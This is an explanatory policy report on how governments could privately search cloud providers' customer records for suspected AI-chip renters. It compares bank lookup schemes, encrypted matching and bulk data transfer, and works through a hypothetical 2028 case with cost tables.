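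Li and colleagues suggest a different version for a government list of suspects. The government writes a formula that equals zero only for its suspects. If the suspects are numbered 2 and 3, the formula is f(x) = (x − 2)(x − 3), or x² − 5x + 6. The government encrypts the coefficients 1, −5 and 6 and sends them to the bank. The bank then calculates r × f(x) + x for each of its customers, choosing a new random number r each time. It does this using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted numbers. For customer 2 the formula equals zero, so the government decrypts the answer and gets 2. For customer 4 it gets 2r + 4, and it can't work out the customer's number because it doesn't know r.

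Either way, the bank doesn't learn whom the government suspects. But encryption doesn't remove the obstacle that the Stored Communications Act poses for cloud providers, because a match still discloses that Pellworth is a customer.

### Australia's encrypted search across banks

The best-documented trial comes from AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency. Criminals who defraud the country's disability insurance scheme may pass the money through accounts at several banks before sending it abroad. Each bank sees only its own part of the route, and banks don't normally report domestic transfers to AUSTRAC unless they find them suspicious. *FinTracer*, by Brand, Ivey-Law and Churchill, describes a system that traces the money without pooling the banks' records.

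Suppose a disability payment arrives at bank A, moves to an account at bank B, and leaves the country from an account at bank C. AUSTRAC sends all three banks a description of the pattern and a key that can encrypt data but not decrypt it. Bank A attaches an encrypted 1 to the account that received the payment. When the money moves to bank B, and then to bank C, an encrypted copy of this tag goes with it. Neither B nor C can tell whether a tag contains a zero. Bank C then sends AUSTRAC the tags of all its accounts that sent money abroad, in random order and without names. AUSTRAC decrypts them and tells the bank which positions in the list are not zero, and the bank identifies those accounts.

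This is an encrypted search by description. The banks know what pattern AUSTRAC is looking for and which of their own accounts fit it, but they learn nothing about accounts held elsewhere. AUSTRAC receives the accounts at the end of the trail and an approximate count of the other accounts it tested.

Brand and colleagues used real Australian transactions to check that the system could detect actual crimes, but they do not report how many cases it found or how many false matches it produced. For the speed tests, they generated artificial data on a national scale, with about 134 million accounts and 268 million transactions, roughly a month's worth. One rented server stood in for each of the four major banks. Tracing money through one transfer took about 600 seconds, so a search of up to four transfers would take about 40 minutes. The servers exchanged 32 gigabytes of data at each step. A cloud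 market with 180,000 business customers has less than one seven-hundredth as many customers as the test had accounts, so computing time would not be much of an obstacle.

Homomorphic encryption might also help if Pellworth split its order among four providers. The providers could encrypt their figures and add them without revealing them to each other, and the government would learn only that the total was 2,000. This would fail if Pellworth had used a different name with each provider, as would the codes that identify investors in the consolidated audit trail.

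The Australian project drew on a government grant of A$28.4 million (Thomson Reuters' *Australia unveils world-first “privacy preserving” fintel encryption project*). A July 2021 entry in *Finance and Insurance*, a list of privacy technologies on the British government's website, describes the project as in development, with 28 financial institutions taking part and a target of more than 100 million accounts.

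For a later project, AUSTRAC used bulk transfer instead. It ordered the four major banks to send it a dataset of cash deposits made at counters and machines, according to AUSTRAC's *Harnessing data clearer picture money laundering*. Its analysts used commercial software to look for unusual clusters in the data. One cluster led them to a person they referred to law enforcement, which acted within 24 hours. AUSTRAC and its partners first used the analytics hub for this work in 2024 and now plan to expand it (iTnews' *Fintel Alliance starts planning its next-gen analytics hub*).

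The two projects had different tasks, so this does not mean the encrypted system failed. An analyst using FinTracer has to describe a pattern in advance. Somebody exploring deposits for patterns that nobody has described yet needs to look at the data. Anyone searching for unknown threats among cloud customers would face the same difficulty, at least until officials had seen enough cases to know what to ask for.

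### Matching between European agencies

Europe has more experience with private matching, but in an easier setting. The financial intelligence units of EU countries exchange information through the FIU.net network. Its Ma3tch software has let them compare lists of suspicious people and companies privately for more than a decade, according to Li and colleagues. A new version of the network, with faster exchange and cross-matching, went live on 3 February 2025 and also connects Europol (IFC Review's *EU financial crime intelligence-sharing platform upgrade goes live* (2025)). According to Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority will host the network and expects to be fully operational in 2028.

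The long use of Ma3tch shows that agencies can use private matching routinely. It is weaker evidence that cloud providers could do the same, because all of Ma3tch's participants are public bodies comparing lists of suspects. A cloud provider would be comparing its whole customer base with a government list, and would have commercial reasons to find as few matches as possible. Projects that involve companies seem to be harder. According to the abstract of a workshop talk published by NIST (2024), the American standards agency, which mentions case studies with the US Treasury and Mastercard, developing such systems against financial crime "remains challenging".

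### Misspelt names, missing records and oversized lists

Private set intersection in its basic form matches only entries that are written identically. If the government's list has "Pellworth Pte Ltd" and the provider's has "Pellworth Pte. Ltd.", the masked versions are completely different, and neither side can see that the originals were close.

One remedy is to compare fragments of names. In an example from Li and colleagues, software splits "peter" into the pairs pe, et, te and er, and "pete" into pe, et and te. Each name's pairs determine which positions the software marks in a row of 12, called a Bloom filter. "Peter" produces seven marks and "pete" five, all of which match marks for "peter". The similarity is 2 × 5 ÷ (7 + 5), or 0.83. The system could treat any score above 0.8 as a match. A lower cut-off would catch more misspellings but also more unrelated companies.

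False matches are more troublesome with encrypted matching than in FinCEN's system, where a bank employee checks a doubtful match before replying. The provider's staff don't know there is a match to check, so every doubtful one goes to the government. Adding a company registration number would reduce these errors, as adding dates of birth did for airline passengers with common names. It would not help with a false identity, which appears as a different entry. Auditors could measure these problems by checking a sample of customer records against company registers and planting test accounts with slightly altered names.

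A dishonest provider can defeat the search by leaving records out. In the example modulo 23, a provider could protect customer 2 by sending masked numbers only for customers 4 and 6. The government would find no match, as if customer 2 did not exist. The simple versions of private set intersection assume that both sides follow the procedure. Brand and colleagues acknowledge that FinTracer doesn't protect AUSTRAC against banks that report false information, but they are less concerned about this because AUSTRAC regulates the banks.

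A cloud programme would need its own way to check that providers search complete customer lists. Before seeing a query, each provider could give an auditor a digital fingerprint of its list, a short code that changes if the list does. The auditor could later use it to confirm that the provider had searched the same list. This would catch a provider that deleted Pellworth after the query arrived, but not one that had never listed it. To detect that omission, the auditor could compare the listed customers' chip-hours with the total the provider had billed. Without Pellworth, the list would fall 4.32 million chip-hours short.

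The government can cheat too, by submitting an enormous list. If it entered every number from 1 to 22 in the example, it would identify all of the provider's customers. With real data, it could enter the entire Singapore company register and receive the name of every registered Singapore company that the provider serves. It could also run many smaller searches, and Li and colleagues warn that repeating such searches can recover an organisation's whole dataset. Encrypted matching would then amount to bulk transfer, and the provider could not object to the names on the list because it could not read them.

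The provider can at least see how many entries the government submits, so the law could set a maximum for each search and each year, and let providers refuse anything above it. An auditor outside the agency would also have to see the names, and could use a complete log to compare each entry with the certificate that justified it. The NSA's improper searches of phone records show why this is necessary.

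FinTracer instead limits the number of results. Brand and colleagues recommend that AUSTRAC and the banks stop a search if it matches too many accounts, because such a broad query is incompatible with privacy. They also protect the counts that AUSTRAC sees during a search. If one search covered 41 accounts and an otherwise identical search excluding a particular person covered 40, AUSTRAC could infer that the person's account fitted the description. The banks therefore add a random number of fake entries. *FinTracer and Friends* (2023) describes using random noise in a similar way when two parties want to know only how many entries their lists share. Such noise is less useful for a named lookup, in which officials need a correct answer about Pellworth itself.

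## A cloud lookup scheme worked through on paper

No government sends lists of names to cloud providers, so this section works through a hypothetical scheme in enough detail to judge the idea. The scheme keeps the outline of section 314(a), in which an agency certifies its suspicion, a central office passes on the name and companies report matches. It changes the parts that would work poorly for cloud computing, and it assumes that Congress has amended the Stored Communications Act to let providers reply.

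### The procedure, part by part

| Part | Banks under section 314(a) | Cloud scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Federal, state, local and some foreign agencies, and FinCEN itself | The FBI, BIS's enforcement staff and two or three other federal agencies |
| Evidence | The agency certifies that it has credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering | The agency gives specific facts pointing to an export violation, serious computer crime or weapons work, and a judge reads them |
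| Companies covered | About 13,000 financial institutions | Providers whose advanced chips exceed 12,000,000 TPP in total, assumed to number 200 |
| Records and period | Accounts from the past 12 months, other transactions from the past six | Customer, owner, payment and login records from the past 12 months, plus reservations and pending contracts |
| Deadline | Two weeks from a fortnightly posting | Seven days from a daily posting, or two days if urgent |
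| Reply | A ticked box for a match, silence otherwise | "No match", or a match with a list of the details that agree |
| Further data | Subpoena or other legal process | Subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the data |
| Secrecy | No end date | A court order for 180 days, which a judge can renew |
| Logging and audit | FinCEN reviews requests; the rule sets no date for deleting names | The office logs every step, an outside auditor checks the log, and providers delete names after 30 days |

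FinCEN's programme spread from federal agencies to local police, so the cloud law would list both the agencies and the offences. The central office also needs to be somewhat independent of the investigators. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is an awkward choice because its own enforcement staff would be sending requests. The Treasury already oversees FinCEN's lookups and has also worked on this subject. When announcing the November 2026 export rule, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

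A 2025 commenter on section 314(a) told FinCEN that a search should require a warrant. A warrant usually requires probable cause, which an investigator may not have at the start of a case. But the cloud scheme already needs a judge to order secrecy, and the same judge can check whether the facts support the suspicion. At 500 subjects a year, that means reviewing about ten subjects a week.

A company's chip capacity is a better test of whether to cover it than its industry label. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024), in the cost analysis for its draft rule, estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The higher figure included every American telecommunications reseller, although Commerce thought most of them did not resell cloud services. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies and data centres, pointed to a census category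 with more than 17,000 members. A threshold of 12,000,000 TPP (the November rule's measure of chip performance) leaves out nearly all of these companies. A provider below the threshold could not serve a customer above the November limit from its own chips, though a customer could still exceed that limit by combining several small providers.

The search period depends on how long providers keep records. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, asked Commerce to cut the draft's retention period from two years to at most 90 days. Pellworth's records could then be gone three months after it finished its ninety-day job and closed the account, quite possibly before any agency had heard of its parent. The scheme has providers keep records for 12 months, but only for customers who have rented large amounts of computing.

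With 200 providers, the office can require each one to reply even when it finds no match, so the office doesn't have to interpret silence, as it would with a bank. One organisation asked FinCEN for guidance on documenting searches that find no match. In the cloud scheme, a provider that finds a match lists the details that agreed, for example "parent's name and bank account". This discloses slightly more than a ticked box, but it lets the office discard weak matches without a subpoena.

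After a match, the agency follows the steps BSA describes in its objections to the 2024 draft. With a subpoena, it can get the customer's name, address and means of payment. It needs a court order for other records, such as how many operations a training run used, and a warrant for the contents of the customer's files. BSA meant this as an argument against automatic reports, but the same sequence works well after a lookup because the agency needs more evidence to get more revealing data.

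Only a small search team at each provider would see the names, and nobody in sales or AI development could join that team. The provider could not cancel an account solely because the customer's name was on the list. When the secrecy order lapsed, the provider would be free to tell a customer whose name had matched.

The auditor would compare a sample of certificates with the underlying case files, and plant test accounts to see which providers found them. A commenter on section 314(a) suggested encryption, access controls and audits to prevent misuse of shared data, but FinCEN announced no change in response. The cloud office would publish yearly totals of subjects, true and false matches, and matches the agency already knew about. The last total would help show how much lookups add to an investigation, which has never been clear from FinCEN's figures.

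### Identifiers for cloud searches

A suspect company can open a new cloud account by registering a subsidiary under another name, as Pellworth's parent did, whereas a suspect opening a new bank account has to get past checks on a date of birth and a taxpayer number. Searching by name can also wrongly flag companies that are hiding nothing. In the earlier worked example, the scheme covers 180,000 customers and the software produces one false match per 100,000 comparisons. At that rate, searching for 500 names a year would produce 900 false matches. Requiring a second detail to match would reduce these to nine if that detail agreed by chance in 1% of them.

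Requiring two details would also lose some real matches, because one may be missing or false. Each request should therefore include several identifiers, and any two that agree should count as a match. The U.S. Department of Commerce's draft rule would have collected most of the useful identifiers, including every name a business trades under. Its list of required details omitted company registration numbers and dates of birth, which are the best way to tell namesakes apart, so the scheme adds both.

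The parent company is the most relevant identifier for export control, because the November rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to customers with parents in China and other restricted places. An operator that did so would already have a searchable list of those customers. But the Internet Infrastructure Coalition reported in 2024 that providers rarely if ever asked who owned a customer. Searching by parent reveals little about individuals, but it can expose a confidential investment. A search for a large conglomerate would also return dozens of harmless subsidiaries.

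Payment details are harder to fake for a large order. Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, warns that attackers use prepaid cards, which is plausible for someone renting a few servers. Pellworth's 4.32 million chip-hours would cost $8.6 million at an assumed $2 each, which is too much to pay with prepaid cards. A bank account number also rarely matches by accident, unless it belongs to a payment agent with many clients. The loss of privacy falls mainly on the suspect, whose account number would go to 200 companies. Masking the number so that software can compare it but staff cannot read it would reduce the risk of theft.

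A contact domain is the part of an email address after the @ sign. People who open an account under a false company name may still give a work address for technical alerts or password recovery. Searching for a company's own domain intrudes very little on other people, but searching for a public email service's domain would return a large share of all customers. The office would therefore have to reject searches for public email domains. A careful customer can evade the search by buying a new domain for a few dollars.

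Network addresses are the most intrusive identifiers and the least certain. Many people can share one address, and addresses are reassigned over time, so a request would have to give exact dates. BSA notes that a single customer may use a service from dozens of places at once. Voci describes attackers who use credentials stolen from other companies, in which case the search might lead to a victim. Login records can also show where an employee has been working, and Voci notes that many foreign privacy laws treat IP addresses as personal data. In this scheme, a network address would count only in support of another identifier.

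### Resellers and foreign providers

The company that owns the chips may have no record of the real user. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a reseller often handles the contact and payment details, and keeps them private because the chip owner could otherwise take its customers. BSA adds that providers cannot see what is in a reseller's systems. If Pellworth had rented through a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, even a perfect search by an American provider might identify only the reseller.

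The scheme would therefore make resellers of large amounts of computing identify their own customers and reply directly to the central office, so the chip owner would not see their customer lists. American providers would enforce this through their contracts. In 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a similar rule, under which providers would list all their foreign resellers each year and suspend those that failed to correct breaches of the AI reporting rules. The list would also have helped Commerce count foreign resellers, whose number it could not estimate.

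Sending suspects' names to every foreign reseller would be reckless, since some may have ties to the suspect or its government. A reseller that the office did not trust could instead give its largest customers' records to an independent custodian to search. This would be a small bulk transfer, but to a custodian outside the government. Encrypted matching could serve the same purpose if the records were clean enough. Either way, an auditor would check that the chip-hours sold to listed customers added up to the chip-hours the reseller had bought.

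Lookups are harder with foreign providers because a data centre in Thailand, for example, has no general duty to answer an American agency. The United States controls exports of the chips, so BIS could make replying to lookups a condition of an export licence. The centre might still break local privacy law by replying, so it would be safer for Thai officials to receive the request and pass it on. That requires an agreement with each host country and adds days to the search.

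Even a foreign provider that wants to help may have little to search, because Voci reports that foreign providers generally do not verify their customers' identities. The Institute for Security and Technology hopes that providers in allied countries might voluntarily join a consortium to deter abuse, an idea in the 2024 draft. Foreign companies seem more likely to share warnings about abuse in such a group than to search for names on a secret American list. Chinese providers would do neither, so the lookup scheme would not reach a company renting chips inside China.

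### One request, March 2028

Suppose the scheme is in force and Pellworth, a subsidiary of the Shenzhen company Corvane, begins its ninety days on 14 February 2028. On Monday 6 March, an FBI agent examining a seized server finds evidence that Corvane is training a model to break into software. The agent doesn't know where Corvane rents its chips and has never heard of Pellworth.

In the certificate, the agent sets out the evidence and explains why the agency cannot tell which provider to approach. The certificate lists Corvane's names in Chinese and English, its registration number, the name and year of birth of a director, Li Wei, a bank account that paid an earlier invoice, and the company's email domain. It also lists a network address, which the central office strikes out on 7 March because the address belongs to a building with forty tenants. A judge approves the rest on 8 March and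 orders secrecy until 4 September. The office posts the request on 9 March, so replies are due on 16 March.

Pellworth's provider replies on 10 March. Its ownership file names only a hired director in Singapore, but the account's technical contact uses a Corvane email address, and the deposit came from the listed bank account. Nobody at the provider had looked up who owned the domain. The provider states in its reply that both the domain and the bank account match, but does not name the customer.

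On 13 March a second provider reports a match. The customer is Corvane Pictures, an animation studio in Toronto with a director called Li Wei. Two details agree, so the rule counts this as a match, but both are weak because the director's name is very common. The office telephones the provider's search team and asks whether the director's year of birth agrees. The team checks a copy of his passport and finds it doesn't. The office closes the match the next day without learning the studio's name. The other 198 providers report no match, three of them a day late.

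The FBI serves a subpoena on the first provider on 14 March and learns Pellworth's name three days later. On 21 March a court orders the provider to hand over the usage records, which arrive on 24 March and show 2,000 chips running continuously since 14 February. On 27 March BIS tells the provider who owns its customer. The provider has no licence to supply computing on this scale to a company with a Chinese parent, so it stops the service at the end of the following day.

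By then Pellworth has run for 44 of its 90 days and completed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly half the job. The search took one day after posting, and the legal steps after the match took 18. If the lookup had followed FinCEN's fortnightly cycle, the match might have arrived as late as 3 April. With the same follow-up, Pellworth would have run until 21 April, its 68th day. The faster lookup would save up to 24 days, but preparing subpoenas and court orders in advance might save nearly as many.

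The request succeeded because Corvane was careless with an email address and paid from a known account. If it had used a new domain and a new account, all 200 providers would have reported no match, and the log would have looked the same as if Corvane had rented no chips.

### What the searches would cost

If agencies name 500 subjects a year and 200 providers search for each, providers make 100,000 searches a year. The table uses FinCEN's two estimates of the time per search and its labour cost of $120.07 an hour.

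| | 4 minutes a search | 32 minutes a search |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours a year | 6,667 | 53,333 |
| Hours per provider | 33 | 267 |
| Total labour cost | $0.8 million | $6.4 million |
| Cost per subject | $1,600 | $12,800 |

The lower estimate looks closer if the records are in good order. If the 900 false name matches each took FinCEN's figure of two hours for a difficult search, and the other 99,100 searches each took its figure of three minutes for a straightforward one, the total would be about 6,755 hours, or just over four minutes per search. The average would reach 32 minutes only if about a quarter of all searches were difficult. That could happen at a provider that keeps its ownership files as scanned documents and searches them by hand. One commenter suggested that FinCEN send its lists directly to the companies that supply banks' software, an approach that would also spare small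 cloud providers some work.

Even the higher estimate is small compared with the cost of identifying customers. This table gives the U.S. Department of Commerce's annual estimates from 2024, with one-off costs spread over ten years at a 7% discount rate.

| Cost | Low | High | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the rule | $3,004 | $0.4 million | Either method |
| Setting up an identity programme | $25,122 | $2.3 million | Either method |
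| Checking new customers | $77,880 | $71.5 million | Either method |
| Updating the programme | $97,440 | $72.8 million | Either method |
| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6.6 million | Either method |
| Teaching foreign resellers | $13,082 | $2.9 million | Either method |
| Handling resellers' paperwork and AI training reports | $25,525 | $15.2 million | Partly reporting |
| Total | $276,633 | $171.7 million | |

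About 91% of each total would arise whether the government used lookups or bulk transfer. The totals are poor estimates, since the higher is more than 600 times the lower. Commerce assumed that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 relevant accounts a year and spend 20 minutes, or $39, on each. A thousand is surely too few for Amazon or Microsoft. Commerce also made an arithmetic error in estimating the government's own costs. Two officials each spending ten hours per notification on 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, would cost $1,023,000, but Commerce gives $409,200.

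The Internet Infrastructure Coalition considered the estimates for providers far too low. One of its members calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up identity checks. The coalition also cited a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells software for customer reviews. Banks in the survey spent $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days on each review. A global bank's corporate clients are more complicated than someone renting a web server, but they are a fair comparison for a company renting 2,000 chips. If customers had access while checks were under way, as BSA wanted, Pellworth could finish its job well before a 210-day review ended.

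Limiting full checks to large customers would remove most of this burden. If each of the 200 providers took on 20 large customers a year, they would carry out 4,000 reviews, costing $2 million to $18 million at the banks' prices. Setting up the checks at $1 million per provider would add $200 million, or roughly $28 million a year over ten years at 7%. Voci also asked for lighter duties for small providers and at least two years to introduce the checks. The chip threshold largely meets the first request, but the second would delay any reliable lookup until the checks were in place.

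The two methods would also require similar amounts of work from providers. If 200 providers each spent eight hours preparing a monthly file, they would spend 19,200 hours a year, at a cost of $2.3 million, which is between the two estimates for lookups. Bulk transfer would cost the government more because analysts would have to review the results. If each review took an analyst a day, 300 reviews a month would occupy about 16 people full time.

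### Three combinations compared

The government could use lookups alone, add triggered reports on the largest users, or collect every customer's records. The next table extends the earlier worked example, in which 100 of 200,000 customers are threats and agencies know 20 of them by name. The scheme covers 90% of the market, or 180,000 customers and 90 threats, and analysts can review 300 flags or reports a month. The table adds the assumptions that 1,000 of the 180,000 customers are large enough to trigger a report and that 30 of those 1,000 are threats.

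| | Lookups alone | Lookups and reports on the largest users | All customer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers whose details reach the government | 47 | About 1,050 | 180,000 |
| Threats found in the first month | 11 | 19 | 17 |
| Threats found after reviewing everything flagged or reported | 11 | 37 | 50 |
| Months needed to review everything | None | 3.3 | 6.1 |

#### Lookups alone

Lookups collect little data about people nobody suspects, don't need analysts to search for patterns, and are hard to expand without anyone noticing. Most of the Chinese AI companies in the 2026 cases were famous before they came under suspicion, and officials may need only a list of names for targets like these.

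The obvious weakness of a lookup scheme is that it can't find a threat no agency can name. The scheme produces no evidence of these failures, so officials would have to look for it elsewhere. Whenever they learned of a dangerous project from a defector, a seized computer or a journalist, they could check whether it had rented chips from a covered provider before anyone requested a search. If most newly discovered projects had done so, lookups were coming too late. Planted test accounts would reveal cases where the agency has the right name but the provider misses the account.

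#### Lookups with reports on the largest users

The best argument for adding a triggered report is that a customer can lie about its owner and purpose, but the provider's meter still records how many chips the customer uses. The report can therefore expose a threat nobody has named, and analysts can realistically read every report if there are only a thousand. The reports would also take little of providers' time. If each took the 20 minutes Commerce assumed for an AI training report, 1,000 would take about 333 hours.

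The usefulness of the reports depends on the threshold. BSA suggested 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 32,000 chips running for ninety days at the speed assumed for Pellworth. Pellworth's job is about a sixteenth of that size and would go unreported. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover it, along with anyone using about 320 chips for ninety days. BSA accepts that any threshold of this kind would include harmless uses and miss powerful smaller models. The scheme could instead use the chip capacity in the November rule, sustained for a week, so that providers would not have to judge whether a customer was training a model.

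BSA would also have customers file their own reports, and the provider would only check that they had done so. This avoids most of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, but Pellworth would report that it was discovering drugs. A report from the provider could at least include the suspicious email domain. Officials could then question the provider, which would have 15 days to answer, as in the 2024 draft.

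In the example, reports find more additional threats in the first month than reviewing flags from the full customer file does, but only because 30 of the 100 threats are assumed to be among the largest users. If fewer than about 24 were, the full file would find more. The assumption is reasonable for companies training large AI models but much too optimistic for hackers, who may need only a few rented servers. The case for this combination therefore depends on which danger the government most wants to find.

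A customer can also stay below the threshold by splitting its order between providers. Providers could help detect this by publishing how many customers they have in each size band, without names. An unusual cluster just below the threshold would suggest that customers were avoiding it. A growing backlog of unread reports would show that the threshold had become too low as ordinary businesses rented more chips.

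#### Routine transfer of all customer records

If Pellworth split its order among four providers under four names before anyone suspected its parent, perhaps only a full file would reveal the split, because software could match the four accounts by their shared bank account or email domain. The file also lets officials search past months as soon as a name emerges, without telling any provider whom they suspect. These are serious advantages for a government that fears an unknown developer more than misuse of the data.

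The programme could fail if analysts read the file too slowly to catch a customer like Pellworth in time. Officials could measure this by tracking the age of the oldest unread flag and the share of investigations that began with the file rather than a tip. A count of searches would be misleading, because most searches might be for people already under investigation.

Misuse and theft are harder to notice. An outside auditor could check each search against the reason given for it. Providers could also add fictitious customers to the file, each with an email address used nowhere else. A message to one of those addresses would show that somebody had leaked or stolen the data.

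Customers might also leave. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition and the Chamber of Commerce both predicted that identity checks alone would drive foreign customers to non-American providers. Neither estimated how many would go, and both had an interest in the prediction. Presumably more would leave if every customer's records went to the U.S. government. If American providers lost large foreign customers while foreign rivals' sales grew, that would suggest the two groups were right. It would also mean that the file was losing the people it was meant to find, since a company like Pellworth has more reason to move than a film studio does.
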